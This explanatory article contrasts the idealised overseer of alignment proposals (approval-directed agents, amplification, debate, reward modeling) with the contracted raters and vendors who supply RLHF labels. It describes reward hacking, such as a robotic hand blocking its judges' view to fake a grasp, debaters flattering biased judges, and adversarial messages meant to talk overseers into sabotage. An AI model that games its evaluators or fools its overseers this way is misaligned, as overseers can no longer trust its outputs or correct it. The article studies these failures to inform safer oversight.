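# The ideal overseer in AI alignment theory and the people who rate frontier models

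## How human judgments become a training signal

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of its theory depends on an overseer, the person or process whose judgment determines what counts as good behaviour by the system. Writers who propose alignment methods tend to describe an ideal overseer with enough time, knowledge, motivation and reflection to judge well. The companies that train frontier models, the most capable language models of their day, get their human judgments mostly from raters, whom they pay to compare, score, write or correct a model's answers. Raters are usually contractors, and are also called annotators, labelers, AI trainers or crowdworkers.

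Raters' judgments reach a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt at a task and learns to repeat what scored well. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for scoring the kindness of a reply or the clarity of an explanation. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward.

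### One comparison

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert gives two chatbots the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One poem is in neat rhyming couplets, and its fish finds an ocean in her own heart. The other opens with a bowl of curved glass, mentions the old story about a three-second memory and rhymes only occasionally. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and according to Lambert, developers use preferences when a question has no right answer.

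A rater reads the request and both poems, then records which poem is better. The rating scale limits what the rater can record. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so someone who found the poems about equal still had to favour one. A five-point scale, like the one used by the public comparison site LMArena, allows a tie. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only a label for which poem won, so the label is the same whether the rater agonised over the choice or clicked at once.

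That label influences a model through several stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them, with numbers, for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, which had learned to predict text from the internet and could continue a passage plausibly but did not reliably do what a user asked.

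Raters first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the raters themselves, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Raters then compared answers to about 33,000 prompts. To collect more comparisons per task, the researchers had a rater rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces thirty-six, but all the comparisons from one task depend on one person's reading of one prompt.

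If several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosopher's study of what raters' judgments are for, treats this aggregation as a separate step. OpenAI mostly skipped it because, to save money, its researchers had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

The reward model then learned from the labels to give a prompt and answer a single numerical score. In the last stage, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to produce answers that scored higher. No rater judged these answers, so every score was an extrapolation from earlier labels. A language model optimized hard enough for such scores will produce answers that score well but read badly. Ouyang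 and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the version that had learned from demonstrations. Developers can also repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, drop the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Particular instructions to raters also seem to have affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied at length that nobody can accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that raters may therefore have favoured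 answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test the explanation, but it illustrates how a line in the instructions could change a model's behaviour through many individual ratings.

### The preference formula

To turn clicks into scores, developers use a formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

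P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the first goldfish poem scores 1.3 and the second 0.5. The gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts a 69% chance that the rater picks the first poem. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are about 2.2 to 1. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Christiano and his co-authors, whose experiment is described below, compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

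During training, the developer adjusts the scores to make the rater's choice more probable. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to that choice, which is 0.37 if the rater picked the first poem and 1.17 if the rater picked the second. Picking the first poem pushes the gap between the scores up with a strength of 0.31, while picking the second pushes it down with a strength of 0.69. The unexpected label therefore has more than twice the effect of the expected one, and a careless mistake on an easy pair has the largest effect.

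*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early remedy for careless clicks, which was to assume that a rater answers at random one time in ten. This lowers the prediction for the goldfish pair to 67% and caps every prediction at 95%, however wide the gap.

With or without that correction, the formula treats the rater as a measuring instrument. It assumes that each answer has a position on one underlying scale and that the rater's click is a noisy reading of which answer is higher. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the usual model in the same way, with a human whose desires fit a single reward function judging an example, subject to some random noise. The paper adds that reality departs from this model in several ways.

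Raters with different tastes can depart from the model without the scores showing it. If 69 raters in 100 choose the first poem, the formula fits equally well whether all 100 share one wavering taste or 69 love couplets and 31 cannot stand them. A developer who has only the scores cannot tell these cases apart, though the second group has no common scale to measure. A single rater can also break the model by preferring poem A to B for its rhymes, B to C for its wit, and C to A for its brevity, because no three numbers can have r_A above r_B, r_B above r_C and r_C above r_A. Lambert lists other factors that the single number has to combine, including tone, length, format and the rater's culture, and notes that people's preferences drift during and after the labelling.

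Still, the simplification works reasonably well. OpenAI's researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters outside the training data, compared with 72.4% for raters in it. Guessing would get half right. All the raters came through the same hiring process, however, so the result is better evidence about that workforce than about people in general.

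### Where the method came from

The formula entered modern reinforcement learning through the 2017 experiment. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots and Atari game players without showing them the reward that the simulator or game would normally supply. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and pressed a key for left, right, tie or "can't tell". They had a sentence or two of description for each task and a general instruction to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For one robot, that meant moving to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. For the games, contractors had to play for five minutes before judging clips. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

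With 700 such labels, the robots came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a perfect label computed from the true reward. On one task the human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. Results on Atari, with 5,500 labels per game, were more mixed. Agents learned most games to some degree, but in Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the researchers thought the short clips might have been too confusing to judge.

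The best-known result is a robot that does backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a ready reward function. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons for this and the other novel behaviours themselves. Contractors worked on the standard tasks, where the true reward was available as a check.

The paper's mathematics takes preferences from "a human overseer", but in its experiments they come mostly from contractors who have two sentences of guidance and record their choices with arrow keys. The difference hardly matters when a robot is supposed to move right, since anyone can see which way it went. It matters much more when the contractor is rating a page of legal advice, which is harder to judge.

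### The people in the chain

For language models, the instructions run to many pages, and more people are involved in producing each label. The developer's policy team decides how the model should behave and writes the guidelines that raters follow. A vendor recruits and manages the raters and sells their work to the developer. A reviewer, usually another contractor, checks the raters' judgments.

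In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, wrote the instructions themselves and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small so that they could talk to it. By September 2026 the workforce was much larger. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, quotes the news site 404 Media on the "thousands and thousands of contractors" who help improve OpenAI's models, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies manage more than 10,000. That many people can't settle hard cases with the researchers in one chat room, so developers have to convey more of what they want through documents, vendors and reviewers. In a typical contract, according to Lambert, buyers discard much of the first batches while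 they narrow down what they want.

A label that survives all this becomes ground truth, meaning the answer that the training procedure treats as correct, whether or not it is. In the 2017 robot tasks, the simulator's own reward could serve as ground truth, and the researchers could compare their contractors' labels with it. The goldfish label has no such independent reference, so the rater's click is itself the standard. In other cases, a developer tests the raters by mixing in gold items, tasks whose answers it has fixed in advance, and looking for raters who answer differently.

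Casper and colleagues point out that a model trained on human approval as a substitute for truth can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. They cite a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its human judges saw only a two-dimensional image, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

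### Other sources of signal

Developers use a better signal than human approval when one is available. A program can check whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Lambert shows how such checks can also produce comparisons without human labelling. For example, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase, ask again without that rule, and mark the first answer as the winner after a line of code confirms that it is in lowercase. People still choose the tests, but no rater has to look at the answers.

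Most of what people ask of these models falls between what a test can check and what is a matter of taste. Developers judge responses to these requests partly with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria written for one task, and partly with AI judges, models that grade another model's outputs in place of a rater. Users also contribute by pressing thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. A user knows the purpose of the question, which a rater has to guess from the prompt alone.

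Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning, conversations that users submit through feedback buttons or otherwise agree to share, data from employees' use of internal models, private datasets from third parties and synthetic data from other models. In the model's system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies a release, Anthropic adds that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Neither document gives proportions, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the model's behaviour comes from raters. The categories can also overlap. According to the 404 Media report that Schwartz quotes, several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, which means that AI produced some of what OpenAI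 was paying for as human judgment.

Raters' comparisons are one of several sources of training signal, and the one that most resembles the overseer of alignment theory, because a person looks at what the system did and decides whether it was good. But the rater's decision may not match their own preference. For example, if a rater compares two poems about a goldfish and prefers the second, but the guidelines ask for regular verse whenever a user requests a poem, the rater marks the first, which is in couplets. The label then reflects the guidelines instead of the rater's preference. The reward model scores couplets slightly higher, and the language model writes more of them for people who have never seen the guidelines and might have agreed with the rater. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

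## The overseer that alignment proposals assume

OpenAI's researchers could say whose preferences InstructGPT followed because they had hired the labelers and written the instructions. Alignment theorists had been asking whose judgment would be good enough to train a far more capable system. Their best-known answers, from 2014 to 2019, all rely on a human with more time, help or insight than a rater gets.

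### Hugh, who need not rate anything

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, gave an early description of an ideal overseer in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He imagined a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called Hugh the overseer and contrasted Arthur with an agent that pursues a goal of its own.

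The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many agents like Arthur at once without spending real time on their decisions. Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give after thinking about each decision for longer than any real person could. This imagined Hugh can examine billions of tiny steps one at a time, and he has powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

To program such an agent, a developer would need a precise question for it to answer. Christiano's easiest case is a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. Arthur asks it how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Upgrading the overseer then only means rewording the question. In the hardest case, Arthur can learn only from examples of Hugh's ratings. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have wanted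 to use it when the stakes were high. RLHF is much closer to the hardest case, because its reward model learns from ratings people actually gave. If they rated in a hurry, the model learns to predict hurried ratings.

Hugh also limits how well Arthur can perform, because Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could see better ones.

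Hugh also has to know how to rate actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes a very bad rating for a collapse and a small penalty for too much caution. If Hugh rated an unnecessary detour 0.995, for example, the detour's expected rating would be just above 0.995, and Arthur would take it. A preference label that records only the winner has the same flaw as the 0-or-1 rating, because it doesn't record how much was at stake.

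Christiano also considered a careless overseer. He argued that if Hugh felt apathetic and evaluated actions superficially, Arthur would behave lackadaisically instead of maliciously, and people would quickly notice. This is reassuring about tired raters, but it depends on Arthur not looking for gaps in Hugh's attention. Christiano granted that an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He proposed that Arthur also choose his internal steps of reasoning by Hugh's approval, so that Arthur would never look for Hugh's mistakes. In RLHF, the reward model scores finished answers, which gives no such protection, so one would expect behavior like that of the robotic hand that blocked its judges' view.

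Christiano also did not think that more reflection was always better. A person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide they were living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

### Amplification and its two overseers

Hugh's assistants are imaginary, but a developer could build something like them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed using copies of the AI system being trained as the assistants, a method it called iterated amplification.

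A human expert H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone. H thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of the AI system answers it. H repeats this, then combines the answers into a reply. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of estimating the number of pineapples in Denmark by asking how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long shops and households store them. The AI system then trains on the question and reply pairs, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. At first its answers are random and H does all the work, but later it can answer whole questions that H once had to split.

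If everything goes well, the result approximates the work of a hypothetical, exponentially large team of copies of the expert, H. With five subquestions per question and ten levels of splitting, the bottom level alone would hold nearly ten million copies. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a model to predict H's decisions, and that model produces most of the training data.

Christiano took the idea to its limit in *Humans Consulting HCH*. It describes a person who can question a machine that perfectly imitates that person, with the imitation also able to consult such a machine, and so on without end. He called this the best precisely specified model he had of a human's "enlightened judgment", but also a pretty problematic one. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described a good answer more plainly as what a human would answer after more thought and with more resources.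 The overseer in these accounts is a process that contains a person. Many of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) share this framework, and a footnote adds that developers need not always use an actual human for the human's part.

The 2018 experiments used a hand-written program instead of a human to split the questions in five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned from tens of thousands of these decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is evidence that the training loop is stable, but Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

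The demands on the overseer depend on the version of amplification. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), found two different overseers in Christiano's writing. The "high bandwidth" overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each question, can read as much of the material as time allows, and can take requests in ordinary language. The main requirement is that this person tries to be helpful. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the AI safety organisation Ought, the human worker likewise has 15 minutes for a short task. Saunders worried about competence in this version, and asked whether people who don't understand a textbook, and who each have 15 minutes with it, could together solve one of its maths problems.

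The "low bandwidth" overseer sees only inputs from a fixed and fairly small set. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano said he would feel pretty safe with a set of 10⁸ possible inputs and pretty unsafe with 10³⁰. A set of 10⁸ is enough for any two words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, or about ten words of typical English. The overseer can pass longer material along to other copies without looking at it. Saunders noticed that with so few inputs, a developer could record the person's response to every one in a lookup table and then use the table instead of the person.

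Christiano proposed the restriction as a security measure. Some possible message may be an "attack", such as a clever argument that would persuade even a conscientious person to sabotage the project. Adding copies of the same person doesn't help, because they would all fall for the same argument. Saunders adds that one corrupted copy could pass the attack to others. Christiano's solution was to break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, so that no copy ever sees one. He also wanted to search the permitted inputs for attacks. One person writing a test message every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to reach 100 million. He expected shortcuts, partly because people who look for attacks deliberately should find them at least ten times as often as random sampling does.

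Even here, Christiano was estimating the resistance of "a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher" who had already been briefed on every issue he and his colleagues could think of.

The restriction greatly reduces the system's ability. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates badly, and if the task is split finely enough, the system might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer". Saunders concluded that such a system would no longer learn how to reason from humans, and that people would have to work out explicit rules of reasoning for the AI to learn from.

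A lookup table reduces the overseer's work almost entirely to following rules. This makes amplification resemble commercial rating, where written guidelines replace some of the rater's judgment, though raters still read whole answers and have to interpret the guidelines. In both, the wisdom has to come from whoever writes the rules, and Saunders shows how easily a sensible-looking rule can go wrong. If a rule splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?", the system would optimize for a possibly mistaken model of the user instead of trying to follow the user.

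### The judge in a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the human a smaller job. Two AI agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, its opponent can object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

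When the claim holds, a judge can settle questions far beyond their own ability. Suppose an agent says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. If asked for separate counts of the lower and upper halves, it must give a false count for at least one of them, or the two won't add up to its total. The opponent points to the false half, the agent splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. In the mathematical version of the argument, debate lets a judge with modest computing power decide an enormous class of problems, but that judge is assumed never to make an error.

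A human judge has to do several unnatural things. Irving and his co-authors want the judge to reward an agent that admits ignorance, but only if it shows that the ignorance is justified. An agent should lose if one flaw in its argument is exposed, even if its other point was more moving. The judge may also have to check steps that use technical words they don't understand. The most serious obstacle is belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and his co-authors cite two studies in which time pressure affected this bias and one in which it did not, so a judge's working conditions may matter as well as their intelligence.

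"AI Safety via Debate" also predicts that a model trained on the judge's decisions would decide most debates, because human time is expensive. That model would have the same role as the reward model in RLHF, so debate would inherit whatever it got wrong about the human judges. In the paper's only formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit.

### Reflective equilibrium and the threshold

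When a question involves values, nobody can look up the correct answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed a way to define it. People answer questions badly because of cognitive and ethical biases, because they lack specialist knowledge, and because some questions take more thought than they can manage. Irving and Askell defined the aligned answer as the one a person would give if they had help avoiding these biases, access to all the knowledge in the world, and unlimited time to think. They called this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy.

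The definition describes about as ideal an overseer as possible, but the paper that proposes it questions whether it corresponds to anything real. Human moral judgment draws on many parts of the brain, and reasoning has a limited role in it, so correcting people's errors may not reveal a consistent set of judgments. The paper also expects people and cultures to go on disagreeing after unlimited reflection. In such cases, it proposes that an AI system recognise the disagreement and either choose an action acceptable to all sides or wait for more human deliberation. The paper considers waiting usually safe, but it is not always possible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other.

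Debate was one way to approximate this standard with real people, and its success depends on how good they are as judges. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who changes their mind when someone exposes the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, while a judge who enjoys having their prejudices confirmed would train agents to flatter them. They conjectured that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They called this only an intuition, and warned that the threshold might vary widely between questions or that the region between success and failure might be very large.

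Their paper mentions a similar theorem about juries. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 35% and 2%. In this simple model, adding judges makes the majority more accurate when each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. However, real judges who have had the same training are not independent.

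Nobody knew whether people fall above or below the threshold. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out how well untrained people judge, whether good judges in one field remain good in another, and whether training, teamwork or restrictions on the debaters would help. They were encouraged by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and found that brief training still helped a year or two later. They suggested that it might be possible to find or train "superjudges". One way to pick them would be to compare their verdicts with those of experts or of people who had more time. But any such filter might introduce its own bias, and it would need questions with known answers, while debate is meant for questions without them.

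*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the conjecture that judges need a minimum level of capability before debate can help them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but mostly did not help weaker AI judges.

### The user as overseer

The proposal by Leike and colleagues is the closest to current practice and requires the least of its human overseer. It uses the same kind of reward model as RLHF, but the feedback comes from the user instead of a rater. They assumed that a model can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", which seemed plausible to them because most people manage to learn what others want. They also assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since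 judging a bare "yes" takes as much knowledge as answering, but thought the assumption would hold again if the agent also had to explain its answer.

When work is too hard for the user to evaluate alone, agents trained in earlier rounds help. Someone judging a fantasy novel might have one agent summarise the plot while others check the spelling and follow the characters. The agent writing the novel may freely distort any aspect that no assistant examines. It was an open question whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from round to round.

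Leike and his co-authors noted that non-experts can often provide the feedback, so this overseer doesn't have to be unusually wise. But the user has one advantage over any rater, because the intentions in question are the user's own.

### What each proposal needs

The table lists what each proposal assumes about its overseer. The two versions of amplification have separate columns because they need very different people.

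| Property | Approval-directed agent | Amplification, high bandwidth | Amplification, low bandwidth | Debate | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few hours per action, all hypothetical | 15 minutes to a day per question | Enough for one tiny input | Enough to follow the exchange | Enough to evaluate an outcome |
| Knowledge | The situation and what the agent is unsure of | How to split a task into parts | AI safety concepts and known kinds of attack | How to check a single step | Their own intentions |
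| Motivation | Rates by expected consequences | Tries to be helpful | Stays cooperative on every permitted input | Puts truth above prior belief | Wants the task done well |
| Reflection | Essential, but not for too long | Spread over many copies | Explicit rules replace intuition | Gives up a belief when shown to be wrong | Little, if outcomes are easy to judge |
| Assistance | Assistants, computers, hindsight | Copies of the AI system | Copies of the AI system | Two opposing agents | Agents from earlier rounds |
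| Standing to decide | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Belongs to the user |

The proposals trade these properties against one another. Debate and reward modeling can work with a less knowledgeable human because they give the human more help, and low-bandwidth amplification gives up the human's intuition to gain security. All of them need the human to act in good faith. Debaters learn nothing from a judge who clicks at random, and they learn only to be brief from one who picks whichever side is shorter.

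The last row gets the least discussion. Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine those of different people, "despite their obvious importance". Irving and Askell wrote mainly about one person's values because that problem was already hard. These limits were reasonable for a research paper, but they mean the theory offers little guidance to a company that trains one model for millions of people.

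### The observer, the user and the employer

The ideal overseer differs from the ideal observer of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge whose approval determines what is morally right. Philosophers usually make this observer impartial and fully informed. An ideal overseer such as Hugh can be partial, or wrong about ethics, and still do the job perfectly, because Arthur will predict his ratings either way. Irving and Askell similarly distinguish actions that humans consider good from actions that are good in some objective and universal sense. They take no position on whether the latter exist, and say only that nobody can yet train an AI system on them.

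The user is the person the system serves. In Leike and colleagues' agenda the user is also the overseer, but the two are different people when a company trains a chatbot on contractors' ratings.

An employer hires, instructs and pays the people who judge. Hugh has no employer, so nobody can tell him to rate an action highly when he thinks it is bad. The proposals hardly mention an employer, although they may need one. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people, who would answer questions and judge debates in millions to tens of millions of short interactions. Some of those people might need training, and others might supervise their peers.

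## The vendors and platforms that supply raters

Irving and Askell guessed that alignment might need tens of thousands of paid judges, a number that no longer looks high. Dzieza (2026) reports in *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, that Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, while its older rival Scale AI claims more than 700,000 workers with degrees. These people write and grade chatbot answers instead of judging debates, and many never learn whose model they are helping to train.

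### From the developer to the rater

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, and people across the industry described the same cycle to him. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and pays a vendor to find chemists. The vendor recruits them, usually through a platform, the website where raters sign in, pick up tasks and get paid. The chemists work until they have produced enough data for a batch, which goes to the developer. Everyone then waits while the developer finds out how the data affected its model. Some vendors run platforms under other names, such as Scale's Outlier and Surge AI's DataAnnotation.

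If the developer returns with more work, its requirements may have changed slightly. New instructions may make each task take longer than the vendor budgeted for, so the vendor cuts pay or tells raters to hurry. The developer may now want only organic chemists, and then the other raters lose the work. It may also not return, because it has enough data or has found a cheaper vendor.

Some vendors get candidates from separate recruiters, and some use subcontractors, so the chain can be longer than this. Reviewers may never have spoken to the people whose work they check.

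The developer knows what the data is for and, after training, whether it helped. The vendor often knows little about the client's plans, though it knows who the client and the raters are. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that developers "want to keep us in the dark", so the vendor tells its workers little in turn. When a purchase falls through, a thousand people the company has trained want to know what happened to the work. Sometimes the developer shares little because it doesn't yet know what data it needs.

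Raters know the least about which developer they are working for. They get a project codename and instructions, and managers call the developer "the client". A rater who works out the client's identity is not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. Some raters are so afraid of breaking this rule that they make up another name for the project's codename when they talk in public forums.

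Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's 2014 proposal, rates an action as he would if he understood the situation. Raters often have to guess at the situation. One of Dzieza's interviewees, Ernest, marked to the millisecond when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. He assumed he was helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations, but nobody had told him.

Raters also have fewer people to ask than in 2022, when OpenAI's researchers answered their contractors' questions about hard cases themselves. Chris, a reality television producer who took work through Mercor, said that when he asked his managers for guidance, he got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". He said people who made bad calls got fired.

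Developers have a reason for secrecy, since a list of the tasks a company is buying would show its competitors where its model is weak. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, thinks secrecy also keeps pay down, because raters who can't prove what they have done can't ask for more. Secrecy also hinders Irving and Askell's search for "superjudges", because the vendor keeps any record of how well a rater judges, and the rater can't take it to the next job.

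### Katya's three projects

Katya is the pseudonym of a former freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing and then lost that work to AI. She answered a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles advertising copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which asked her to interview on camera with an AI named Melvin. She closed the tab, but a few weeks later, still unemployed and needing a new place to live, she accepted an invitation to apply. Melvin, who had a male voice, asked her specific questions about her résumé.

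The job offer arrived some weeks later. To accept, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for grading the answers. The pay was very good and she liked the work. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Katya had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment.

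Her second offer came by email at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. This time she evaluated conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. The criteria included whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, which she had to judge without knowing for certain who the users were. Managers announced new tasks at half an hour's notice, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out.

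The third project resembled the first, except that she also had to find requests the model would fail at. She had the same amount of time and earned $8 an hour less. By then she had applied for dozens of jobs on the platform and got three. She eventually applied to a coffee shop, hoping for steadier hours, and then got a notification on her phone that one of her projects had resumed.

This is one person's account, and Dzieza could interview only workers willing to talk to a reporter, who may be unhappier than most. But nearly all the Mercor workers he interviewed said demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Heidi Hagberg, a Mercor spokesperson, didn't dispute the cancellations. She said project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

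### The main suppliers

Scale AI has the largest reported workforce. The Austrian privacy group noyb puts the number of freelancers on Scale's Outlier platform above 900,000 in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). They write prompts, rank answers and do other tasks. Neither noyb's figure nor Scale's count of graduates measures how many people had work in a given week, so neither is comparable with Mercor's 30,000.

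noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as Scale's best-known customers. That list probably mixes current clients with former ones. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google planned to leave Scale after Meta bought a large share of it, and OpenAI said at about the same time that it was winding down its work with the company.

Surge AI attracts less attention than Scale but may sell more. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge's 2024 revenue had passed $1 billion, compared with $870 million at Scale, and that its customers included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Dzieza, Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators, McKinsey principals and platinum recording artists among its workers. He also interviewed a Texan with a master's degree in divinity who taught voice models to sound sorry when a user's dog had died. One morning the Texan signed in to DataAnnotation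 and found no tasks and a support button that no longer worked. This happens so often that workers call it "the dash of death".

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies through AI interviews. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. By October 2025 it was worth $10 billion. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was in early talks at a valuation of $20 billion in July 2026, and lists its customers as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors, but it also sells general labour. About 5,000 people worked on one Mercor project for Meta, tagging the contents of Instagram videos.

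GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, rates answers for Google under a more conventional outsourcing arrangement. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had started with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and that its team had grown to almost 2,000 people, mostly in the United States. Many of the super raters had advanced degrees. Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 contractors in August 2025. Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed these workers and were responsible for their working conditions.

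Google also told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, GlobalLogic's raters are testing the models, and their scores aren't training labels like those used for InstructGPT. The scores could still influence a model indirectly if Google changes whatever the raters mark down.

Newer entrants include Micro1, Alignerr and Handshake, a job site for students and graduates that began offering AI training work in 2025. Uber sells this work too. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, quotes Uber's chief executive as saying that some AI training jobs on the platform require PhDs. Raters waiting for work on one platform sign up for others, so adding the vendors' totals would count many people more than once.

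| Vendor | Platform | Size | Reported clients | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Outlier | Over 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb | Meta; earlier OpenAI and Google | Generalists and graduates in many countries |
| Surge AI | DataAnnotation | Revenue above $1 billion in 2024 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Graduates, writers, specialists |
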